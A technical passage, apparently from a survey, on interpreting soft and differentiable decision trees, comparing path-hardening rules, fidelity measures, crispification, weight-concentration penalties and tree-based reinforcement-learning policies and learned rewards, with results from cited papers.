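The contributions add up to a mixture prediction of 0.572, so the model answers "yes". The greedy path turns left at the root, because 0.45 is below 0.5, and left again at the next split, which leads to A. The most probable path leads to D, but D gives "yes" a probability of only 0.2, so this path supports the opposite of the model's answer.

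This happens because the left side of the tree splits its probability almost evenly between two leaves that agree. A and B together hold 0.55, but each holds less than D's 0.405. The greedy path ends at A, which gives the right answer but holds only 0.286 of the path probability. A also gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, while the model gives it 0.572, so someone who saw only A's path would greatly overestimate the model's confidence.

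The last column of the table shows the effect of sharper gates. For a sigmoid gate, the logit ln(g/(1 − g)) equals β(w·x + b), so multiplying every logit by 10 is the same as multiplying β by 10. The three gates become 0.119, 0.310 and almost exactly 1. A's path probability rises to about 0.61 and D's falls to about 0.12, so the most probable path now ends at A. It switches to A once the multiplier passes about 2.9. The greedy path ends at A for every positive multiplier, because multiplying a logit by a positive number can't change its sign.

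Sharpening also raises the mixture prediction from 0.572 to 0.790, although the input, the split boundaries and the leaves stay the same. Raising β in a finished model therefore creates a different model, whose paths don't explain the original model's outputs.

### Choosing between the two rules

If any leaf has a path probability above 0.5, the greedy path and the most probable path are the same. A path probability is a product of numbers no greater than 1, so every branch on the path to that leaf must also have a probability above 0.5, and the greedy path follows each of those branches.

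When they differ, only the greedy path works as an if-then rule. It turns right where w·x + b is above zero and left otherwise, so every input that meets the same conditions takes the same path, though some of the conditions may be redundant. In the example, the most probable path, which leads to D, turns right at the root even though the input lies on the left side of the root's boundary, so the path's first condition is false for this input. The choice of D also depends on the left split, which isn't on D's path. If the gate there were 0.20 instead of 0.48, A would have a probability of 0.44 and would replace D.

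The leaf on the most probable path has the largest weight in the mixture, so this path usually describes a soft prediction more closely than the greedy path does. The greedy rule is better if readers will treat the path as a list of conditions. In either case, an explanation should mention when the two rules give different paths.

### Measures to report with a path

The first number to give is the path probability of the chosen leaf, because it limits how far the leaf's output can be from the model's. Let P be the path probability of the chosen leaf, Q the probability it gives to "yes", and R the average of the other leaves' outputs, weighted by their path probabilities. The mixture prediction is

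ŷ = P·Q + (1 − P)·R,

so ŷ − Q = (1 − P)(R − Q). Both R and Q lie between 0 and 1, which means that ŷ and Q differ by at most 1 − P. A leaf that holds 0.95 is therefore within 0.05 of the model's output, whatever the other leaves predict. For D the limit is 0.595 and the actual difference is 0.372.

By the same reasoning, the mixture must predict the leaf's most probable class whenever P(1 + d) > 1, where d is the gap between the leaf's two highest class probabilities. A leaf that gives one class probability 1 needs a path probability above 0.5, and one that is split 0.9 to 0.1 needs more than about 0.56. When a tree predicts quantities such as prices, the possible error depends on how far apart the leaf outputs are, so the explanation should state the difference between ŷ and Q directly.

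The effective number of leaves describes how widely the input spreads over the tree:

N = 1 / Σ_ℓ P_ℓ².

N is 1 when one leaf holds all the probability, and it equals the number of leaves when the probability is evenly spread. In the example it is 3.15 out of a possible 4, and with the sharper gates it drops to 2.18. N does not depend on what the leaves predict, so an input spread over ten leaves with the same output has a high N even though any one of those leaves would describe the output correctly. N should therefore be reported with the difference between the chosen leaf's output and the model's.

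A third measure is the smallest margin along the path, where the margin at a split is the probability of the turn taken minus 0.5. On A's path the margins are 0.05 and 0.02, so a slight change in the input could move the path to B or to the other side of the tree. On D's path they are −0.05 and 0.40. A negative margin means the path takes the less probable turn at that split, which can happen only under the rule that picks the most probable path overall.

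Margins depend on how sharp the gates are. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises A's smallest margin from 0.02 to 0.19, though the input is no further from the boundary. The distance |w·x + b|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, doesn't change with sharpness and is a better guide to how much the input would have to change to cross the boundary. With a backbone, this distance is measured in the space of learned features and can't be converted directly into a change in the raw input.

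The last measure, fidelity, applies to the whole model. It is defined here as the share of test inputs on which the soft and hardened models predict the same class. Each hardening rule needs its own fidelity figure. Path probabilities and effective numbers of leaves should also be reported as distributions, because averages can hide the inputs that matter most. If the chosen leaf has a path probability of 1.0 for 90 inputs and 0.3 for another 10, the average is 0.93, even though the path is a poor explanation for those 10.

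### How concentrated trained trees are

The best-known evidence that trained trees behave almost like hard ones comes from Kontschieder and colleagues, who plotted the gate values of thirty trees of depth 15 for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. After 100 passes through the training data, many values were still intermediate. After 1,000 passes, they were heavily concentrated near 0 and 1, and Kontschieder and colleagues concluded that each image reaches only a small subset of the leaves with reasonably high probability.

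However, gates near 0 and 1 don't guarantee that one path dominates, because the probabilities along a path are multiplied together. If every turn on a path has a probability of 0.95, the leaf's probability is 0.86 after three splits, 0.63 after nine and only 0.46 after fifteen. The plots also combine all the gates in each tree. In a full tree with 15 levels of splits, a path passes through 15 of 32,767 gates, so most of the plotted values come from splits that a given image hardly reaches. Path probabilities would show more directly whether one path dominates.

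In *Visualizing the Decision-making Process in Deep Neural Decision Forest*, Li and Cheng (2019) trained single trees of depth 9 to classify handwritten digits and small photographs, and recorded the most probable path for each test image. For a random sample of images, they also reported the probability of reaching each split on that path, and they describe the tree as "very decisive" on this basis. They noticed that the model's routing was uncertain when it mistook a dog for a bird. This is only one case, but it is a reason to check whether errors are more common among inputs with low path probabilities.

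Li and Cheng found the same concentration near 0 and 1 in a model that locates 66 points on a face. The model refines its estimate in ten stages, each with three trees of depth 5, so fully explaining one prediction requires thirty paths even when every gate is decisive.

*ResOT* (2020) presents a tree for classifying neural signals that rounds each gate to 0 or 1 at test time, which amounts to following the greedy path. The paper warns that this approximation may lose information, but it reports no measured loss in performance and attributes this to the low uncertainty of the routing.

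Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) provide the most useful figures in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, because they tested both hardening rules and reported fidelity as well as accuracy. Each split in their model, ProtoTree, tests whether an image contains something similar to a learned image patch. The results are averages over five training runs.

| Dataset | Prediction rule | Accuracy | Fidelity to the soft tree |
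|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | Mixture | 82.20% | – |
| 200 bird species | Most probable path | 82.19% | 0.999 |
| 200 bird species | Greedy path | 82.07% | 0.987 |
| 196 car types | Mixture | 86.58% | – |
| 196 car types | Most probable path | 86.58% | 1.000 |
| 196 car types | Greedy path | 86.43% | 0.992 |

Nauta and colleagues conclude that ProtoTree can safely be converted into a hard tree. The figures support this almost perfectly for the most probable path and slightly less well for the greedy path. The greedy path's results on the bird images also show why accuracy can't replace fidelity. Accuracy fell by only 0.13 percentage points, but the predicted class changed for 1.3% of the images. Most of these changes either cancelled out in the accuracy figure or replaced one wrong answer with another, and in each of those cases the greedy path explained a class that the soft tree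 had not predicted.

High fidelity doesn't necessarily mean that one leaf carries most of the prediction. After training, nearly all of ProtoTree's leaves either favoured a single class or were close to uniform, and Nauta and colleagues removed the uniform ones. The pruned bird tree had about 202 splits and so about 203 leaves, or roughly one for each species. The mixture's probability for a species is therefore close to the path probability of that species' leaf. The most probable leaf will then nearly always have the same class as the mixture, even if its path probability is only 0.1 and the other leaves' are lower. The fidelity of 0.999 is therefore only weak evidence that one leaf carries most of the prediction. The greedy rule's 0.987 is stronger evidence, because the greedy path could easily end at a leaf for another species if many gates had outputs near 0.5.

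Hardening sometimes lowers accuracy more. *NBDT* (2020) describes a hard mode for neural-backed decision trees that sends each image to the child with the most similar representative. On CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy only from 94.82% to 94.50%. Accuracy fell further on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, from 77.09% to 74.29%, and on TinyImageNet, from 63.77% to 61.60%. Without the extra loss term that trains the network to suit the tree, the gaps on these two harder datasets were 4.3 and 5.9 points. Training can therefore reduce the drop in accuracy, but a small drop on an easy dataset doesn't guarantee a small drop on a harder one.

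### A confident prediction from an undecided tree

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *QDSP*, present a model that uses hospital discharge data to predict which of two outcomes a very low birth weight infant will have, death or cerebral palsy. As an example, they trace the path of an infant with cerebral palsy, for whom the model predicted that outcome with a probability of 0.9997. The tree has three levels of splits and eight leaves, and the most probable leaf had a probability of 0.170, compared with 0.125 for each leaf under an even spread.

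A leaf can reach a probability of 0.170 after three splits if each turn has a probability of about 0.55, close to a coin toss. Wang and colleagues propose using Shannon entropy and Gini impurity to measure how widely the probability is spread across leaves. Gini impurity is G = 1 − Σ_ℓ P_ℓ², and the effective number of leaves is 1/(1 − G). When the top leaf has a probability of 0.170, the effective number is between 6.0 and 7.9 out of 8, however the rest of the probability is distributed.

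In an ordinary soft tree, such a spread could produce 0.9997 only if almost every leaf predicted cerebral palsy with near certainty, and then the choice of path would hardly matter. But QDSP's leaves store no outputs. The model feeds the eight path probabilities and the original clinical variables into a multilayer perceptron, a small conventional network, which computes the prediction. It then averages the results of four such submodels, each with its own tree and selection of variables.

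The path therefore can't account for the prediction the way a path in the credit tree can. The clinical variables reach the final network without passing through the tree, and there is no leaf output to compare with the prediction. Hardening the tree wouldn't solve this. It would give the final network a single 1 and seven 0s, which is very different from the evenly spread values in this example.

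Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the highlighted path shows a dominant tendency and isn't a deterministic decision path. They also tested the leaves by adding 0.1 to one path probability at a time and measuring the change in the prediction. Some leaves with low probabilities had more influence than leaves with higher ones, which is further evidence against treating the most probable leaf as the reason for the output. The test is flawed, though, because as the formula is written, the other seven probabilities stay the same and the total becomes 1.1, which the tree can never produce. Moving 0.1 from one leaf to another would avoid this.

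It is also unclear how much the tree contributes. The full model reached an accuracy of 0.920, compared with 0.900 for a version that selected variables the same way but had no tree. The study had 51 infants, so the difference amounts to about one child. The tree appeared to improve the ranking of infants by risk, raising the area under the ROC curve (1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one) from 0.908 to 0.971, but this improvement is also uncertain with so few infants.

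### When the soft and hardened models disagree

The simplest remedy is to deploy the hardened model, so that the path leads to the output people receive. Frosst and Hinton did this by using only the most probable leaf, and accepted slightly lower accuracy because one path is much easier to explain than the whole tree. For 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, a path through eight splits involves 6,272 weights, while the whole tree has almost 200,000. They use this single-leaf output for the rest of their paper, so the accuracies they report there are for the model that the paths explain.

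Using the hardened tree for prediction is the right choice when the tree is meant to explain its decisions and the loss of accuracy is small. That loss has to be measured for each model, as the results for neural-backed trees show. The leaf probabilities also need checking, because the mixture loss trains them to be averaged across leaves. One way to correct them is to replace each leaf's output with the class frequencies among the training inputs that the hardened tree sends there. A hard tree's output also jumps at its boundaries. In the example, a small change in the input could move it from leaf A to leaf D and lower the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.2, while the soft tree's output would hardly change.

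If hardening lowers accuracy too much, the next option is to retrain with sharper gates. Moayyedi and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, wanted maintenance rules that bridge managers could inspect, so they needed a tree that kept its performance when hardened. They first tested their method on artificial data with two variables and four classes, using a tree with 63 splits. Their hardening replaces every gate with a threshold and every leaf with its most likely class, so the hardened tree follows the greedy path. It keeps all the weights at each split, while crispification would keep only the largest. The temperature T in their results is 1/β, so a lower temperature means a sharper gate.

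| Temperature during training | Soft accuracy | Hardened accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 100 | 46.90% | 27.05% |
| Fixed at 1 | 90.35% | 83.10% |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 77.55% | 76.05% |
| Lowered from 100 to 0.01 | 80.70% | 80.65% |
| Lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 91.85% | 91.80% |

With the standard sigmoid, at a temperature of 1, hardening cost more than seven points. Very sharp gates from the start nearly closed the gap but made the tree much less accurate, which Moayyedi and Yang attribute to unstable gradients. Lowering the temperature gradually worked best. Their schedule is

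T(s) = T₀ · (T_min/T₀)^(s/S),

where s is the current stage and S the total number of stages. From 1 to 0.01, the temperature passes 0.1 at the halfway point. The starting value matters as well, since a start at 100 cost about eleven points compared with a start at 1. Moayyedi and Yang suggest starting at 1 if the inputs have been scaled to a standard range.

These results come from one simple dataset. The test set had 2,000 examples, so the remaining gap of 0.05 percentage points is one test example. Individual predictions could still differ even if accuracy were equal, so anyone who uses the method should also measure fidelity. They should check the gate values on real inputs as well as the final temperature. Retraining produces a new tree, so paths extracted from the old one no longer apply.

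Sometimes neither change is possible, for example because the soft model is already in use and someone needs an explanation of a past decision. The explanation should then include several paths. One method is to list the leaves from most to least probable until they cover a set share of the path probability, such as 90%. In the example this takes three of the four leaves (D, A and B, 0.955 in total), so the explanation is accurate but not much simpler than the full tree.

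Grouping leaves that share the start of a path can shorten the explanation. A and B both lie to the left of the root and favour "yes", so the explanation need not separate them. It could state that the root sends 55% of the input left, where the average answer is "yes" with a probability of 0.85, and 45% right, where it is "no" with a probability of 0.77. The reader can then see that the decision depends mainly on one test and that the input is close to that test's boundary, so a person should review the decision if it matters.

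## Reading splits on named input variables

Even when one path accounts for most of a prediction, understanding it requires working out what each split tests. This is easiest when the tree has no backbone and its splits use variables that a person can name, such as an applicant's age, the angle of a pole or the brightness of a pixel. The weights and threshold at each split then fully define the test, and the main obstacle is the number of weights.

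### Reading weights as a filter

A variable xⱼ with weight wⱼ adds wⱼxⱼ to the sum z at a split. Positive products push the input right and negative products push it left. The weights describe the split in general, while the products show how each variable affected a particular input. For example, a pixel with a large weight adds nothing to z if its value is 0 in that image.

For images, a reader can arrange the weights in the same positions as the pixels and view them as a picture, called a filter. Frosst and Hinton show a filter whose important weights lie in the two gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8. Suppose these gaps contain eight pixels, each with a weight of 0.5, and that b = −2, β = 1 and all other weights are zero. A 3 with stray ink on one of these pixels has z = −1.5 and goes right with probability 0.18. An 8 with ink on seven of them has z = 1.5 and goes right with probability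 0.82. The reader can also see from the filter that ink on three more gap pixels would bring the 3 to the boundary.

This reading holds only for the inputs that usually reach the split. The filter also gives a value for a 7 or a 0, but that value means little because earlier splits send most of those digits elsewhere. Frosst and Hinton therefore label each branch in their drawing with the classes still likely there.

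Individual weights can mislead in other ways. A weight depends on its variable's units, so an income in dollars gets a weight a thousand times smaller than the same income in thousands of dollars. Multiplying each weight by its variable's standard deviation makes the weights comparable. A pixel that is zero in every training image gives its weight no gradient. Unless a penalty shrinks it, that weight keeps its random starting value and appears in the filter as meaningless texture. Correlation between variables also makes their individual weights hard to interpret. If two variables are always equal, the weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) all give the same sum, so the −2 doesn't show that larger values of the second variable send an input left.

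Frosst and Hinton's other example needs more caution. The root of their Connect Four tree separates play at the edges from play in the centre, and they conclude that the game has two distinct subtypes that develop differently. The filter shows what the root tests, but the split is weak evidence of two natural types because their balance penalty encourages even splits anyway. The filter also describes an imperfect model of the game, since even the best of their eight-level trees predicted only 80.60% of outcomes correctly.

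Frosst and Hinton concentrated on spatial data because filters learned from it are easy to draw. Most tabular data has no spatial layout, so a split on 40 variables can only be shown as a list of 40 numbers. For this reason, Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, consider oblique splits hard to interpret on most datasets. They except splits on two variables, whose boundary can be plotted as a line.

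### Splits on one variable

Yang, Garcia Morillo and Hospedales (2018), in *Deep Neural Decision Trees*, avoid weighted sums by giving every variable its own soft split. Their model, DNDT, divides the range of a variable x into n + 1 bins at trainable cut points c₁ < c₂ < … < cₙ. It computes how much x belongs to each bin as

π = softmax((wx + b)/τ),

with w = (1, 2, …, n + 1) and b = (0, −c₁, −c₁ − c₂, …, −c₁ − … − cₙ).

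The softmax turns the n + 1 scores into shares that add up to 1, and τ is a temperature. The weights w are fixed, so training moves only the cut points. Each score equals the previous one plus x − cᵢ, so the scores rise from bin to bin as long as x is above the next cut point and fall after that. The bin containing x therefore has the highest score.

Yang and colleagues illustrate this with cut points at 0.33 and 0.66, which give the scores x, 2x − 0.33 and 3x − 0.99. For x = 0.5 these are 0.50, 0.67 and 0.51, so the middle bin has the highest score. Its share is 0.37 at τ = 1, 0.72 at τ = 0.1 and almost exactly 1 at τ = 0.01. With a single cut point, the upper bin's share simplifies to σ((x − c)/τ), which is the ordinary sigmoid gate on one variable with β = 1/τ.

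DNDT then creates a leaf for every combination of bins and multiplies the shares to get its path probability. A path is easy to read because it states one range for each variable and the order doesn't matter. But a tree with D variables and n cut points per variable needs (n + 1)ᴰ leaves. With one cut point per variable, 10 variables need 1,024 leaves, and the 42 variables of a Connect Four dataset would need about 4.4 trillion.

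For datasets with more than 12 variables, Yang and colleagues therefore trained ten trees, each on ten randomly chosen variables, and combined their predictions by voting. They acknowledge that this sacrifices interpretability, and it often reduced accuracy too. On Covertype, which has 54 variables, the forest classified 49.0% of test cases correctly, while an ordinary decision tree reached 93.9%. The ordinary tree came first or tied for first on eight of the 14 datasets, and DNDT did so on five.

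Many of DNDT's conditions have no effect, because training can push a cut point beyond the range of the data. A reader can drop these conditions from every path. In ten runs on Haberman's Survival, a medical dataset with three variables, DNDT always ignored the same two. This reduces the eight leaves to two and every path to a single condition. An ordinary decision tree, which was less accurate than DNDT (66.1% versus 70.9%), ranked one of the ignored variables as the most important. A path therefore reliably shows what this model tests, but another model of the same data may test something else.

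One-variable thresholds also handle some patterns badly. If risk is high for both the young and the old, a path has to test age twice. Upadhya and Cohen replace the threshold with a curve f(x) for a single variable and send the input left when f(x) ≤ 0. A reader can plot the curve to see which ranges go left and which go right. On their toy dataset, two such splits replace six thresholds. They build these trees one split at a time instead of by gradient descent, but the idea is useful for tree layers too, because it shows that a test can be readable without being a simple threshold.

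### How crispification can reverse a split

People often want simple rules from a tree that has already been trained with oblique splits. Crispification turns each split into a hard threshold on its most heavily weighted variable, and usually also reduces each leaf to its most likely output. The result looks like an ordinary decision tree, but it can send inputs down a different branch than the original tree would.

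Suppose a split sends an input right when 0.6x₁ + 0.5x₂ > 0.7. The input (0.5, 0.9) goes right, because 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.75. Crispification keeps only x₁, which has the larger weight. The left side of the inequality is now 0.30, so the input goes left, and every later condition on its path comes from the wrong subtree.

This input was close to the original boundary, but the main problem is that the crisp split sends no inputs right if both variables range from 0 to 1. Dividing the threshold by the remaining weight gives the crisp rule x₁ > 1.17, which no input in that range can satisfy. The original split would send about 27% of inputs right if the values were evenly spread.

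The rule fails so badly because dropping x₂ treats it as zero, while training set the threshold for typical values of both variables. Replacing x₂ with its average of 0.5 gives a threshold of (0.7 − 0.25)/0.6 = 0.75, which a quarter of inputs pass. Centering all variables at zero before training has the same effect. But the example input still goes left, and no threshold on x₁ alone can reproduce a boundary that depends on both variables.

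Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much performance this loses. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and its policy is the function that chooses an action for each state. They trained soft trees as policies and then crispified the best ones. They did the same with rule lists, in which one branch of every split leads straight to a leaf. The table shows the average reward (higher is better).

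| Task | Soft tree | Crisp tree | Soft rule list | Crisp rule list | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 499.5 | 500 | 414.4 | 500 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 97.9 | −88 | 84.5 | −78.4 | 87.7 |
| Tracking wildfires with drones | −32.0 | −36.4 | −32.3 | −39.8 | −86.7 |
| A StarCraft II skirmish | 6.6 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 0.7 | 6.6 |

The crisp tree was almost as good as the soft one at balancing the pole but far worse at landing the spacecraft. Tree size probably explains part of the difference, since the best tree for the pole had two leaves and the best one for the lander had 32, which left crispification many more splits to alter. Anyone who used the crisp lander tree to explain the soft one would be describing a much worse policy.

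The formula printed in Silva and colleagues' paper keeps the variable with the largest weight, whereas later work describes keeping the one with the largest absolute weight. For a split with weights (0.2, −0.9), the printed formula selects the first variable and the later version selects the second. If the selected variable's weight is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and a crisp rule that keeps the original direction sends every input to the wrong branch.

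### Training the crisp tree itself

Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) object in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* that crispification produces a tree inconsistent with the one the agent learned. Their interpretable continuous control trees (ICCTs) are crisp throughout training. Each time the agent chooses an action, the model finds the variable with the largest absolute weight at every split, compares only that variable with the threshold and follows a single branch to a leaf. Straight-through gradients let the unused weights keep updating, so a split can switch variables when another weight becomes the largest.

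In the earlier example, an ICCT would have tested x₁ alone from the start of training. A threshold that no input could pass would have affected the reward, and gradient descent could have moved it. The reader therefore sees the same tree that was used in training. The only difference is that the agent randomly varies its actions during training but not afterwards.

Each ICCT leaf holds a linear formula instead of a fixed output because driving requires continuous actions, such as a steering angle. The designer sets how many variables the formula may use. Two inputs at the same leaf can get different actions, so an explanation has to give the formula as well as the path. In the lander policy that Paleja and colleagues draw, each formula uses only one variable, so it adds little to read.

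They tested ICCTs on six control tasks, four of them in driving. They report that the trees matched or outperformed the baselines, by up to 33% in driving, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the deep networks. They also ran a policy on physical robots in a scenario with 14 cars. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) repeats the maximum gain of 33% and adds that people can verify such trees mathematically.

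A crisp policy can also be trained without soft splits. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents DTPO, which uses the gradient of the loss and conventional methods for growing regression trees to improve a hard tree step by step. DTPO performed about as well as VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate a finished network. At least one tree method beat the neural networks in 4 of the 17 environments.

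### Penalising spread-out weights

Between a dense oblique split and a single variable lies a compromise that keeps the weighted sum but pushes most of the weight onto a few variables. Yang (2026), in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, calls this model EU-DDT. It first converts the weights at a split into shares,

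ρⱼ = |wⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖ|,

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The concentration of a split with d variables is

C = (Σⱼ ρⱼ² − 1/d) / (1 − 1/d).

C is 0 when all variables have equal shares and 1 when one variable has all the weight. Training adds λ(1 − C̄) to the loss, where C̄ is the average of C over all splits and λ sets the penalty's strength. The effective number of variables, 1/Σⱼρⱼ², works like the effective number of leaves in the measurement of path probabilities. For the weights (0.6, 0.5) it is 1.98 out of 2, so crispification would discard almost half of the test's weight.

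Yang compared this penalty with L1 and L2 penalties, which shrink the weights' absolute and squared values, on a wine dataset and a dataset of small digit images. The results are averages over five runs.

| Dataset and penalty | Effective variables per split | Largest share | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, none | 8.94 | 0.18 | 100.0% |
| Wine, L1 | 5.23 | 0.33 | 100.0% |
| Wine, L2 | 8.49 | 0.19 | 100.0% |
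| Wine, concentration | 1.54 | 0.78 | 93.9% |
| Digits, none | 45.28 | 0.04 | 92.3% |
| Digits, L1 | 30.13 | 0.12 | 94.9% |
| Digits, L2 | 43.25 | 0.05 | 96.0% |
| Digits, concentration | 9.06 | 0.70 | 94.6% |

The penalty clearly concentrates the weights, but its effect on accuracy is harder to judge. The wine test set has about 36 cases, a fifth of the 178 in the dataset, so an accuracy of 93.9% over five runs means 11 errors in 180 predictions, or about two per run. On the digits, accuracy rose from 92.3% to 94.6%, but it rose further with L1 and L2, so the gain seems to come from penalising the weights in any way rather than from concentrating them. The comparison of concentration is also uneven, because Yang used a different λ for each dataset, 5 for wine and 0.1 for digits, but kept the L1 and L2 strengths at 0.1 for both. A stronger L1 penalty might have concentrated the weights more.

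The averages for the digits also hide large differences between splits. A split whose largest share is 0.70 can have at most 1/0.70², or about 2, effective variables. An average of 9.06 is therefore possible only if some splits still spread their weight over more than 20 pixels while many others depend on one or two. A reader needs the figure for each split on the path.

The same penalty worked on policies for balancing a pole and for a small version of Pac-Man, though each task had only two runs. In one representative run of each, the effective number of variables fell from 2.94 to 1.62 for pole balancing and from 9.46 to 1.96 for Pac-Man, and both agents still succeeded in every test episode. The work is a single-author preprint based on a master's dissertation, and user studies and tests of single-variable rules are left for future work. The tree is also still soft and averages its leaves,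 so even a split concentrated entirely on one variable doesn't guarantee that a single path determines the prediction.

### Reading an agent's policy

Each leaf in a policy tree holds the future reward expected from each action if the agent learned by Q-learning, or the probability of choosing each action if it learned by a policy-gradient method. Silva and colleagues recommend policy-gradient methods for soft trees after analysing a problem with four states and one threshold, where the best threshold was 2.5. With Q-learning, the threshold could stop moving at five points, only one of them at the best value, while with the policy gradient it could stop only at about 2.47. If the threshold stopped in the wrong place, the tree would still show the reader accurately what the policy does, but the policy would be badly trained.

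It helps to remove splits that make no difference before reading a crisp policy. The full pole-balancing tree of Silva and colleagues contains two splits whose branches lead to the same action, and many rules in their lander list are unreachable because earlier rules match every input. If these were left in, an explanation would include conditions that don't affect the action.

In the wildfire policy, the crisp tree splits on how far north and west the fires are and never outputs a move south or east. This suits the simulation, where fires always spread from the southeast to the northwest, but a drone using this policy couldn't follow a fire that spread the opposite way. This limitation is obvious from the tree, but readers can't see it from the average reward in the simulation.

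Silva and colleagues also tested whether people can use such policies. They gave 15 participants a crisp tree, a crisp rule list and a simplified neural network for the pole-balancing task. For each model, participants saw five states, predicted the agent's action and then rated how understandable and usable it was. Participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them (p < 0.0001 for each comparison).

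The network in the study had only binary weights and no non-linear functions, so it was easier to work through than the real one. Participants who saw the real network afterwards said they would have given up. However, the policy was very small, and the reported results cover ratings and time but not how often the predictions were right. The study is good evidence that people can work through a small crisp tree more easily than a network, but we can't tell from it whether they could spot a flaw like the one in the wildfire policy, or whether the advantage holds for a tree with 32 leaves.

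### Why one path explains only one step

An agent chooses an action at every time step, and each action has its own path. A path might show that a lander fired its left thruster because it was rotating too fast. It doesn't show what the lander will do next, because that depends on the state the firing produces. An episode of 200 steps has 200 paths. Together they record what happened, but they don't show a plan, and a policy that maps the current state to one action may not represent one.

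*Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (Hirota, Sane and Paleja, 2026) addresses this by having each leaf output a plan of the next ten actions. The agent can use these plans in two ways. With temporal ensembling, it makes a new plan at every step and takes a weighted average of the actions that the last ten plans gave for that step. With temporal prediction, it carries out only the first action of the current plan, and the other nine are trained to match the actions it later takes.

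The choice between temporal ensembling and temporal prediction affects how much of the action the current path explains. Under temporal ensembling, a plan's weight shrinks by a factor η with each step, which Hirota and colleagues set to 0.75. The newest plan then has a weight of 0.26, so about three quarters of the action comes from plans made at earlier steps, possibly at other leaves. Under temporal prediction, the current path explains the whole action, and the rest of the plan is a forecast that may turn out wrong.

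Hirota and colleagues tested both methods in four simulated tasks with three runs each. They obtained the best plan-producing trees by starting from a tree that imitated a trained network and then training it further with reinforcement learning. The table gives average rewards.

| Model | Lane keeping | Inverted pendulum | Lunar lander | Lunar lander with wind and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, one action | 185.3 | 1,000 | 293.8 | 272.1 |
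| Tree, one action | 193.7 | 1,000 | 287.8 | 247.5 |
| Ensembling tree, from scratch | 178.7 | 1,000 | 259.3 | 160.8 |
| Prediction tree, from scratch | 162.2 | 1,000 | 297.0 | 229.2 |
| Ensembling tree, from imitation | 195.2 | 1,000 | 284.7 | 258.4 |
| Prediction tree, from imitation | 195.5 | 1,000 | 294.3 | 246.2 |

These figures fit the abstract's claim that the best trees match neural networks in three of the four tasks. A passage in the results also reports a match in all four, but the trees were 12 to 27 points behind in the windy lander task. Ensembling did especially poorly there when training started from scratch, and giving older plans more influence lowered the reward from 231.2 at η = 0.5 to 143.6 at η = 1. An agent that sticks more closely to the plans it has shown is easier to anticipate but slower to react to gusts.

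With plans, much of the explanation is also in the leaf rather than the path. The parameter counts imply that the best trees for the first three tasks have two leaves and therefore a single split. In the ordinary lander task, each leaf contains 20 linear formulas, two for each of the ten steps, with 180 numbers in total. The path is one short condition and the plan is easy to display, but a reader has to examine those formulas to see why the plan contains each action.

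The plans can still provide useful warnings. Hirota and colleagues ran the planned actions through a model of the windy lander task to predict whether they would lead to a crash. This produced predictions in 96 of 100 test episodes, and 65 of them (67.7%) were correct. The method caught 15 of the 17 crashes, about seven steps ahead, but 29 of its 44 crash warnings were false alarms. Always predicting success would have been correct in 79 of the 96 episodes, so the predictions are useful for the crashes they catch rather than for their overall accuracy. They also require a model of the environment, which the tree doesn't supply.

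For one of these runs, Hirota and colleagues traced a path that reached its leaf because angular velocity was at least 10.14 and horizontal position was at least 1.04. An engineer can check whether those thresholds make sense and then examine the steps just before the predicted crash.

### Reading a learned reward

A policy's path shows what triggered an action but not why that action counted as good. In *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, Kalra and Brown (2023) use a tree to represent the reward instead. The tree assigns a reward to each state and is trained on comparisons between pairs of trajectories, which are sequences of states. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of two trajectories, the modelled probability that a person prefers the second is σ(R₂ − R₁). Gradient descent adjusts the tree to make the recorded preferences likely,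 and an agent then learns to maximise the resulting reward.

In their pole-balancing experiment, the true goal was to keep the pole within 12° of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. A program, not people, supplied the preferences based on this goal. The trajectories came from random actions, which usually make the pole fall long before the cart leaves the track, so the data contained little information about the limit on the cart's position.

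The tree had three splits and only two input variables, the cart's position and the pole's angle, so Kalra and Brown could plot each gate's value for every combination of the two. The plots showed that the tree rewarded small pole angles but had no clear boundary for the cart's position. An agent trained on this reward still scored 190.9 to 200 out of 200 from the usual starting position. When the cart started near the edge of the permitted range, it scored less than 9, while an agent trained on the true reward scored 172. Kalra and Brown call this a silent misalignment, because the agent performs well for the wrong reason. A neural network trained on the same preferences had the same flaw, but Kalra and Brown could find it only by training an agent and testing it.

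Kalra and Brown built the gap into the data and knew where to look. Their experiment shows that a tree can make a missing condition visible, but it doesn't measure how often someone would notice one they didn't expect.

They next used images of digits as states, with each digit's value as its reward. To read a split, they started with a blank image, switched on one pixel at a time and recorded how much the gate changed. For digits 0 to 3, the root separated 1 and 2 from 0 and 3. One of the lower splits used the middle vertical stroke to tell a 1 from a 2, and the other used the central point of the 3 and the left curve of the 0. With digits 0 to 9 and a tree of depth 4, they could see some patterns but found it hard to describe exactly how the tree routed its inputs.

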